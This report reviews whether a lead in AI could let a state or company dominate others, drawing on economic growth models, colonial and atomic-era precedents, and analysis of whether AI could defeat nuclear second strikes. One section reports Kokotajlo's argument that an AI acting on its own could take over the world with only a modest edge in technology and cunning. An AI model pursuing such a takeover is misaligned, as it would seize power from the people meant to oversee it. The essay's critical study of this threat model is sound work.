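The philosophers say that none of their considerations is conclusive. For instance, AI might help companies keep thieves out, and governments might be reluctant to attack a rival's data centres. Their conclusion is therefore modest. In their table of payoffs, where the numbers only rank outcomes, the value of racing against a rival who holds back falls from 4 to 3, the same as when both hold back, so racing is no longer always the better choice.

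### Factories, experiments and materials

Outside software, the leader still has to build what its AI designs. Critics of the dominance doctrine say that a wonder weapon may require physical experiments and large amounts of power, may have to be integrated into an existing army, and may fail when soldiers first use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed slowly, which could stop a leader from producing enough weapons in time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" as one possible outcome of the first AGI, in which bottlenecks hold up progress and competitors soon catch up.

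In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is desk work. He cites the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent.

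If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, not ten, because the remaining 31 to 51 per cent is the cost of making and launching the products, including materials, components and technicians. Pimpale argues that components would get cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, and most of the difference is research and testing. But some of that testing has to happen on real hardware.

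He also describes a contest between $1 million missiles and $10 million interceptors, which the side with the missiles wins easily on cost. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price a hundredfold, to $100,000, but the tenfold cut he forecasts would only make the two weapons cost the same. Even so, cutting costs by a factor of two or three would give a state a large military advantage, roughly equal to doubling or tripling its procurement budget while its rivals' budgets stayed the same, though the extra equipment would take years to arrive.

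### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by becoming far richer than all other countries combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes this route, setting aside military intervention. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls its conclusions tentative.

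Under ordinary exponential growth, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. With AGI and capable robots, a country could turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up. Forethought illustrates this with the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times the economy's current size, so the larger economy always grows faster.

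In an example with two self-contained economies of size 60 and 40, *k* is set so that the larger starts out growing at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent. After ten years their sizes are 150 and 67, and after fifteen they are 600 and 100, so the larger economy's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. The formula makes the larger economy's output infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, so the model can only describe growth until it reaches some physical limit. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

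Trade makes the condition stricter. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the other three quarters trade with one another, they act as one larger economy and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already produce. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that share alone by leading in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 per cent. A share of 25 per cent can't rise eightfold, so the comparison works only if it means American output relative to everyone else's, which would go from one third to eight thirds, or a share of 73 per cent.

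No country makes everything it needs, though. To produce advanced chips on its own, the United States would have to rediscover what ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, has learned over decades. Forethought replies that if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of world output and soon make up the loss through growth. The leader could also reduce its trade ties gradually, or threaten to end them to get better terms. But it would keep its share only if every country lost the same proportion of its output. If a leader with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of its output while the others lost half of theirs, the two sides would end up with equal output.

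Forethought finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Laggards can copy what the leader had to discover, which is one reason Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. AI may spread even when a country tries to keep it at home, because the best use for American AI would often be abroad. It could direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which could then build the next generation there. The American government could forbid such sales, but that would make American companies poorer, and they might lose customers to China.

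Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world if it made a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, but is unsure whether any country would. It thinks the most likely case is a bloc of the United States and its allies extending today's controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in a coup might make the same effort.

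A commenter on LessWrong, a discussion forum where the essay was also posted, thinks secrets will be easier to keep than this suggests, because once AI systems do the research, no human needs to know the important results and spies have nobody to recruit. The commenter believes that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps months, if nobody attacked or embargoed it. Secrets may be safe inside a data centre, but foreign buyers can still take products apart. And if software progress levelled off while factories still had years of growth ahead, other countries could get equally good AI in time to share in most of that growth.

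A bloc may also hesitate for fear of setting a precedent. If 51 equal partners out of 100 can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Forethought answers that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government can stop half of its economy from breaking away.

Forethought considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could turn a lead in AI into rule over other states. The company would need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world, which has $400 trillion worth. If it began with $1 trillion and had nine months before rivals caught up, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought earlier estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with about $1.7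 trillion. It now thinks faster doubling is more plausible, because it assumes the company would be using the much better AI that follows an intelligence explosion.

### Using the lead and keeping it

A country leading in AI would still have to deal with retaliation, even if it had far better weapons or a far larger economy. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* argues that if even 5 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear arsenal survived a first strike, it could do vast harm to the United States.

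The leader might also decide against domination. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. But Patell and Guest explain that a record of restraint may do little to reassure rivals, because governments change and officials change their minds. No official has ever held this much power, so rivals can't infer much from how officials behaved with less. And Pimpale expects any party willing to use such an advantage to take the first workable opportunity, since waiting gives competitors time to catch up.

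To make its rule last, the leader could force every other country to stop developing advanced AI, but it would have to enforce the ban everywhere for as long as it wanted to rule. A purely economic lead would eventually shrink, because the leader would reach the limits of technology while the others continued to catch up. Forethought suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country with 90 per cent of world output could make its lead permanent by taking 90 per cent of the solar system. It is less clear whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take nearly everything, since the others would have strong reasons to stop it.

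Patell and Guest note that rivals may expect an American advantage to be temporary. If so, they would need reassurance only until the balance changed, which is easier to give than a permanent promise.

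## What past technological leads did and did not win

No state has yet tried to use a lead in AI to rule other states, but several have held large leads in other technologies. Their gains ranged from an empire to a treaty opening two ports, and the size of the lead explains only part of the difference.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and was the only country with one until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Those four years are probably the closest any state has come to a decisive strategic advantage, but the American arsenal was small. The Department of Energy (1993) published the official count, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures.

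| Year | Official count of bombs | Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

Even the lower figures may overstate what was ready. In the spring of 1947 the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, and nobody had assembled any. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first delivery system as a B-29 bomber carrying a single bomb. Through 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty B-29s that could do this, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets.

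In September 1945, the Army Air Forces sent General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, a study that put the minimum requirement at 123 atomic bombs and the ideal at 466. Groves replied in *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945) that the number was excessive. By the official count, the stockpile did not pass 123 until 1949, the year the American nuclear monopoly ended, or 466 until 1952.

A war plan of December 1948 called for 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The following May, a committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated what such an attack would achieve if it fully succeeded. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity, but it did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its army to lose the ability to advance quickly into Western Europe.

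Some Americans and Britons argued for a preventive attack, one made to stop a rival from becoming stronger, or at least for threatening one. In January 1946 Groves wrote that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb. Two of the most prominent public calls came in 1950, after the United States had lost its atomic monopoly. The government disowned the one made by the Secretary of the Navy, and the Air Force suspended the general who made the other.

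American officials felt little urgency partly because they thought they had more time. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. Their spies had sped up the work by stealing the American design. The United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, and many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong.

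The American nuclear monopoly is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than people often think. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that the United States did not use it for conquest, but for most of the period it could not have conquered the Soviet Union with the bombs it had. The years just afterwards are a better test. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs to about five Soviet ones, and by 1952 it had 841, yet it still did not attack. By then, though, the Soviet Union could have dropped a few bombs on America's European allies.

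It is hard to say what the American nuclear monopoly won. It did not keep the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in June 1948, though it may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the aircraft that supplied the city. Norris is critical of the whole effort to stay ahead, writing that the Soviet Union eventually matched each American advance and that the superiority "could never be sustained or taken advantage of".

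### Steamships, quinine and rifles

European states used their technological lead to conquer much of the world in the nineteenth century. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick reports that Europeans occupied or controlled 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800 and over 84 per cent in 1914. He argues that the motives for empire were old, and that new tools made it cheap enough to pursue. Pruet and colleagues cite the book as a precedent for AI's effect on the balance of power.

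European navies had long ruled the open sea, but they could do little far up a river until they had steamships. In the First Opium War (1839–42), British steamers towed warships up the Yangtze and blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing, and China soon accepted British terms. In tropical Africa the main obstacle was malaria. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to fever, while another in 1854, whose members took quinine every day, lost none. Rifles that soldiers could load quickly from the rear, and later machine guns, then let small forces defeat large ones. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army killed some 10,000 men in a morning and lost about 50.

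Two of these tools, the steamship and quinine, had civilian uses. Much of the lead came from combining them with weapons in places where nobody else had steamships, quinine or such weapons.

Two years before Omdurman, the Italian army fought an opponent that did have modern weapons. Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia had spent years buying rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's, which had then hoped to make him a client. At Adwa on 1 March 1896, his army of about 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of some 17,000, and Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October. Menelik could do this because his state could raise money and men, and because rival European powers were willing to sell him weapons.

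At Isandlwana in 1879, about 20,000 Zulu soldiers, most of them carrying spears, overwhelmed a British force of about 1,800. Britain sent more troops and defeated the Zulu army a few months later, in July. Ethiopia closed the gap for a time by buying European weapons, and its independence lasted longer, but in 1935 Italy attacked again with better ones, including aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until 1941.

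Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, notes that the machine gun helped attackers whose opponents had none, but favoured the defence in the First World War, when both sides had it. A state can therefore learn the wrong lesson about a weapon from wars against opponents who lacked it.

### Japan after Commodore Perry

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy entered the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers. Japan had restricted foreign contact for over two centuries and had nothing that could drive them off. Perry delivered a letter demanding relations, left, and returned the next February with a larger squadron. A treaty signed in March 1854 opened two ports to American ships. A second treaty in 1858 opened Japan to general trade on unequal terms, with tariffs that Japan could not set.

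The United States could have bombarded Edo, but it wanted coal, supplies and trade, and it had no army within reach to occupy the country. From 1861 it was also fighting a civil war.

The humiliation helped bring down Japan's military government, and reformers took power in the emperor's name in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. They opened the first railway in 1872 and introduced conscription in 1873. Japan defeated China in 1895. In May 1905, fifty-two years after Perry's arrival, its navy destroyed a Russian fleet at Tsushima. It won with battleships from British yards, so Japan, like Menelik, had gained from a leading power's willingness to sell.

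Allan Dafoe, who works on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, uses Japan to illustrate a wider pattern in the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. He argues that technology creates new options and that military and economic competition pushes societies to take them, because those that adopt a powerful new capability tend to outcompete those that don't. Japan fits this pattern well, since its rulers had managed without steam power and modern guns until others arrived with them. But the pattern also depends on having time to respond, and Perry's demands were modest enough to leave Japan fifteen years to change its government and several decades to build a navy.

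Within a generation, Japan was using what it had learned for aggression as well as defence, as Drexler's second premise would lead one to expect. In 1876 it sent warships to force Korea to open its ports, much as Perry had done to Japan, and in 1910 it annexed the country.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

States with navies and treasuries won all the leads described so far. Writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo examined three conquests by a few hundred or a thousand men, mostly without help from home. He used them to dispute the claim that taking over the world requires first having more power than everyone else combined. He had in mind an AI acting on its own, but the argument also applies to a small group of people using one.

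Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a textbook, gives 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlán, and fought his way out in 1520. He returned with local allies in 1521 and took the city. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized its emperor, Atahualpa, at a meeting. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* puts Atahualpa's nearby army at about 40,000 men, or about 240 for each Spaniard. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

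Kokotajlo thinks technology is only part of the explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He attributes the rest to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports and building forts along the African coast for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over, since a moderate advantage in technology and cunning has sometimes been enough.

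Many readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out disease. Smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán, and Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* holds that the epidemic did as much as weapons and strategy to let Cortés take the city. An epidemic and a civil war had also weakened the Incas before Pizarro met Atahualpa. Kokotajlo answers that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had already held their emperor captive, that it killed Cortés's allies too, and that it played no part in Albuquerque's victories. He adds that even if disease had removed nine tenths of an empire's strength, the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds. One critic replied that a society that loses nine tenths of its people also loses its chain of command, so its strength falls by far more than nine tenths. Kokotajlo's argument about timing in Mexico is the stronger one, but the critic is probably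 right that the damage to organisation would be worse than the death toll suggests.

Local allies are a more serious problem for the idea that a tiny force conquered Mexico. In the final assault Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and, by Kokotajlo's figures, 80,000 to 200,000 allied warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly one per cent of his side. The Tlaxcalans and others fought because they hated Aztec rule. Kokotajlo counts the alliances as a product of Spanish diplomacy, which is fair, since the Spaniards ended up ruling the allies too. But diplomacy could not have raised an army of that size if the Aztecs' neighbours and subjects had been content.

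Atahualpa also seems to have known nothing of the Spanish conquest of Mexico eleven years earlier. Japan's rulers had heard about China's defeat in the Opium War before Perry arrived, and it made them more cautious about fighting him. Governments that watch one another's technology closely would be hard to surprise as completely as the Incas were.

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit his conclusion. He says he had not heard of Albuquerque when he began writing, but predicted that a third such conqueror would exist around the same time, looked for one and found him. That is some evidence of a pattern, but he searched only for successes. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four of them survived. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513, the year Kokotajlo says he completed his plan. Without a list of all such expeditions, nobody can say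 how often a small force with better weapons wins.

The English East India Company is a further precedent. In 1757 its commander Robert Clive, with about 3,000 men, defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army was perhaps fifteen times as large. Clive had secretly arranged for one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back. Eight years later the company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for further conquests. It acquired its wealth through political control, whereas the company in Forethought's scenario would have to outgrow the rest of the world's economy before gaining such control.

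### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Power has shifted less often through conquest than through decades in which one country's economy grew faster than another's. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that gains most from these slower shifts is the one that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy, whoever invented it. He argues against the usual view, called leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by inventing first and dominating a few new industries.

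His first case is Britain's industrial revolution. Cotton output soared after new spinning machines were invented, but textiles accounted for only a small part of the later rise in productivity and income per head, according to the summary of his evidence in the IMF's *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024). Mechanisation across many industries contributed more. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, yet the United States became more productive by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. A century later Japan dominated consumer electronics, but American firms used computers across more of the economy.

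Ding attributes the differences to the supply of ordinary engineers. A country needs a few brilliant inventors to create a technology and many competent people to adapt it to each factory and office. Britain trained such people through evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, and the United States later trained them through computer science degrees.

Even so, technologies take a long time to spread. *Engines of Power* (2021), which applies the same theory to armed forces, describes how the main productivity gains from electricity came only after factories replaced the central power source that drove all their machines with a separate motor for each one, which meant reorganising the whole plant.

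In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory identifies general-purpose technologies only in hindsight, and that a lag of decades makes it of little use to politicians. David Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States partly because it had far fewer people, but more because of its culture, by which he means its politics, its institutions and a lack of urgency about reform. Ding replies that Japan came close despite its smaller population, with income per head at about 85 per cent of the American level in the early 1990s and total output at 71 per cent. China's total output is now about 65 per cent of America's, and its output per head is much further behind. Ding's figures show that Japan's challenge was real, but they don't separate the effect of computers from everything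 else that went wrong in Japan after 1990.

In a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE, Ding says that his book does not fully explain why Britain became a great power. In it, he examines how new technology led to economic leadership, if technology was the driving force. Economic leadership is also much less than rule over other countries. Britain at its height governed about a quarter of the world's land and still had to bargain with France, Russia and the United States.

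Horowitz reaches a similar view from military history. He writes that AI is an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon, so its effect depends on how armies use it. In his theory of adoption capacity, an innovation's spread depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it. Rivals soon adopt an innovation that is cheap and fits their existing habits. When it is expensive or disruptive, the few who manage the change gain a lasting edge, whether or not they invented it.

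Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy was the best in the world at using battleships and wanted aircraft mainly to spot targets for them. The American and Japanese navies, with less invested in battleships, turned the carrier into a floating airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to copy their carriers and failed. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, radios and aircraft, and Germany won in France because it had worked out how to use them together.

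Horowitz sets out two possibilities for AI. If armies can adapt commercial AI, it will spread quickly and nobody will stay ahead for long. If the most important military systems have no civilian equivalent, or need more computing power than most countries can afford, the leading powers will widen their lead over the rest. He does not say which is more likely, but in a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's general-purpose character to limit the advantage of moving first in most areas.

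In 2018 Horowitz wrote about narrow AI, systems built for one task such as playing Go. He put artificial general intelligence outside his scope, but he doubted that it would arrive in a single event or that one country could gain a large enough lead to secure its position before others caught up. Today's frontier models are far more general than the systems he analysed, so the case he set aside now matters most. His doubt is reasonable if progress stays gradual, but the history he draws on doesn't show whether it will.

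### From these cases to AI

Cortés and the colonial armies show that a technological lead can bring conquest and decades or centuries of rule. The atomic monopoly shows that an enormous lead can also go largely unused. These cases count against both the claim that the leader in AI is bound to rule the world and the claim that no lead could ever bring such power. Drexler, who writes "may well", makes a weaker claim than either.

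We cannot estimate how likely such an outcome is from four episodes that people remember because they were striking. Historians seldom write about the many small leads that faded before anyone used them. The conquerors in these cases also ruled only regions of the world.

The time scales may not carry over either. Pruet and colleagues suggest the early Cold War as the closest parallel to AI, because several powerful technologies at once forced governments to rethink their security. They add that governments have never experienced a century of military science arriving every decade. At that pace, Japan's fifty-two years would shrink to about five, but only if training officers and building shipyards sped up as much as research did.

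None of the earlier technologies could design its own successor. Machine tools came closest, since they cut the parts for better machine tools, but engineers still had to design them. Ding's argument depends on the shortage of such engineers, and AI might end that shortage. In the roundtable, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If AI can adapt itself to each factory and army, the long delay in Ding's cases would shorten for whoever has the AI, which could include countries trying to catch up.

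## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

The American atomic monopoly ended before the United States had enough bombs to exploit it. A state that pulled far ahead in AI today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, in Russia's case thousands of them. Their protection is a second strike, nuclear retaliation by forces that survive an enemy's first attack. A state that can retaliate this way can destroy the attacker's cities even after losing its own army, so nobody can safely conquer it. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that this threat was central to keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war. Unless AI can remove the threat of retaliation, the leader in AI may become rich and well armed without ruling any other nuclear power.

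Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, republished by the Bulgarian site Fakti as *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They note that the American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get either government to do what it wants.

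Nuclear weapons protect only the nine states that have them and, less surely, the allies those states promise to defend, so a leader in AI could still overpower any other country. A nuclear threat is also believable only when the stakes are high, such as when a government could fall or lose territory. The leader might therefore win many smaller disputes even with nuclear powers.

### What a disarming attack requires

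An attacker would need to do most of the following:

- find the enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, and destroy them at nearly the same moment as its silos and bombers;
- break the command system before an order to retaliate gets through;
- intercept the missiles that survive;
- trust all of this to work on the first try, since nobody can rehearse it against the real target.

Suppose the enemy's forces consist of 100 targets and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

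| Chance of destroying each target | None of 10 survives | None of 100 survives | None of 300 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target, an average of one target in 100 survives. A surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy told the 80,000 Hours podcast. A state with only ten targets is in much greater danger than one with 300.

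The attacker can deal with independent failures by sending more weapons. If each weapon has a 99 per cent chance of success, sending two per target raises the chance of destroying any one target to 99.99 per cent and all 100 to 99 per cent. But many failures would share a cause. For example, the enemy may have moved its whole force after a warning, or one software fault may affect every missile of the same type.

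If a single shared fault accounted for the whole 1 per cent failure rate, the attack would destroy all 100 targets 99 times out of 100, compared with 37 if the failures were independent. The other time, all 100 would survive, and extra weapons wouldn't help because they would have the same fault. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a fault, no number of weapons can raise the chance of complete success above 90 per cent. The attacker also can't measure that chance well, since some shared faults would appear only when everything ran at once against a real enemy.

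*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify the gamble:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

Here *π* is the chance that the strike succeeds, *D* is the damage from retaliation and *I* is the upfront cost. If *I* is negligible, a 37 per cent chance of success requires a prize worth about 1.7 times the damage. At 90 per cent the prize need only be worth a ninth of the damage, and at 99 per cent about a hundredth. A leader who placed a very high value on ruling the world might accept a 99 per cent chance, if anyone could establish that it was that high. The paper argues that the risk of retaliation does not restrain the race to AGI in this way, because whoever wins will dominate the loser completely. That argument assumes that AI can defeat a second strike, which is the point in dispute.

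Strategists disagree about whether a disarming attack has to be perfect. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it must be very nearly perfect, because even a small surviving fraction of the arsenal would be devastating. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation" instead, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy says that how much damage a country would accept is a political question rather than a technical one.

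An attacker that wants to rule the world also has to disarm more than one enemy. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale says a state would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all other states' arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. An attacker with an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming each of two rivals has an 81 per cent chance of disarming both.

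### Submarines

Submarines are usually the hardest nuclear forces to find, and the United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, which are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide with one another. Only low-frequency sound travels far, the ocean distorts it, and submarines are getting quieter while shipping makes the background noisier.

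AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to be useful on their own. These could come from sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that might pick up a submarine's wake. Underwater drones could monitor large areas.

The number of sensors needed to find submarines across the oceans depends heavily on each sensor's range. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. By a rough calculation, if a sensor could detect a quiet submarine from 5 kilometres away, covering that area would take at least 4.6 million sensors. At 50 kilometres it would take about 46,000, because the area each sensor covers grows with the square of its range. Submarines use only part of the ocean, which lowers both numbers, but some sensors would have to sit in waters the enemy defends. A large enough advance in sensing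 could therefore make an impractical project feasible, though still expensive.

The submarine's owner can respond by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its fleet close to home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick that concludes missile submarines will probably remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

Assessments from 2026 broadly agree. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) says that, for now, the laws of physics keep the seas "far from transparent". In O'Connor (2026), *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, Bruce Jones of Brookings says physics limits the range, speed and long-distance communication of underwater drones. American drone projects have also been slow. Boeing's large Orca is about five years late, and the Manta Ray, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, may need another decade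 to be ready for operations.

The AI that navies are testing is more modest. In an exercise near Hawaii in July 2026, American helicopters dropped sonobuoys (floating listening devices), and a Lockheed Martin system helped the crews identify what the buoys heard. According to company figures in Peck (2026), *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter*, a crew can now follow eight buoys at once, twice as many as before, and operators can teach the system a new sound in under five minutes. This makes it easier to recognise a submarine near a buoy, but it doesn't tell the crew where in the Pacific to drop the buoys. The £90 million that Britain is investing in autonomous systems, sensors and AI to track Russian submarines (Schuler, 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*) is a small fraction of the price of one missile submarine.

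None of this settles what would happen if research sped up. In OpenAI's paper, Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of its service.

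*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also warns that a country replacing its nuclear forces at the present pace might be unable to stay ahead of an adversary whose AI keeps finding new weaknesses. The first Columbia-class submarine, for example, has been under construction since 2020. Its builders expect to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. The paper adds that it is unclear whether any modification could protect the present systems.

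The example from Pruet and colleagues is hypothetical. Ten times as much research need not produce ten times the progress in detection, partly because the noise of the sea makes detection difficult and partly because someone still has to build and place the sensors. But the mismatch they describe is serious. A navy can update a sensor network's software overnight, while a submarine's hull stays much the same for decades. Its crew can change its route and use better decoys, but the submarine's safety would then depend on how well those measures worked. John Shanahan, a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to reliably locate submerged missile submarines could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate.

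### Launchers, command systems and missile defence

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they hide under nets, in tunnels and beneath bridges. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers in public, so there are pictures to train a model on.

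An attacker that knows roughly where a truck-mounted launcher is can bombard the whole area with nuclear warheads. The area grows with the distance the truck can drive before they land. In half an hour, roughly the flight time of a land-based missile, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area is about 2,830 square kilometres. Real trucks mostly keep to roads, but driving faster still helps the defender by enlarging the area the attacker must cover. Decoys and netting also help, and neither requires advanced AI. A state could also shoot down enemy satellites in a crisis to create gaps in surveillance.

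An attacker that disabled the command system might not need to find every weapon. The American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. AI-assisted hacking might disable warnings or block orders, and Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible route and the hardest to assess. But an intruder would need lasting access, which the defender might discover, and could test its software only on an imperfect model of the network. Some command bunkers also lie under at least 700 metres of solid rock. Even cutting communications may not stop retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack would therefore be most useful for gaining time to destroy the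 weapons.

Missile defence has to find and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound within half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could predict trajectories, help to distinguish warheads from decoys and design cheaper interceptors. But it would learn from data on enemy missile tests, and the enemy can falsify those tests.

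A missile defence that fails against a full attack could still stop the few missiles left after a successful first strike. If five missiles survive, and the attacker fires three interceptors at each, with each interceptor having an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance of stopping all five is about 96 per cent. Judging each part of a disarming attack separately therefore understates the danger. Decoys largely restore the attacked country's ability to retaliate. If each missile carries one warhead and ten decoys that the interceptors can't tell from it, the attacker needs 165 interceptors instead of 15 to fire three at every object.

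### Fearon's case for deterrence

The American political scientist James Fearon gives one of the fullest arguments that nuclear deterrence will survive AI. His chapter "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution" appears in a collection from the research organisation RAND, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state could use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country as small and poor as North Korea would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea can now deter an invasion by itself. Fearon compares the old kind of conflict to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill, and a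 crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

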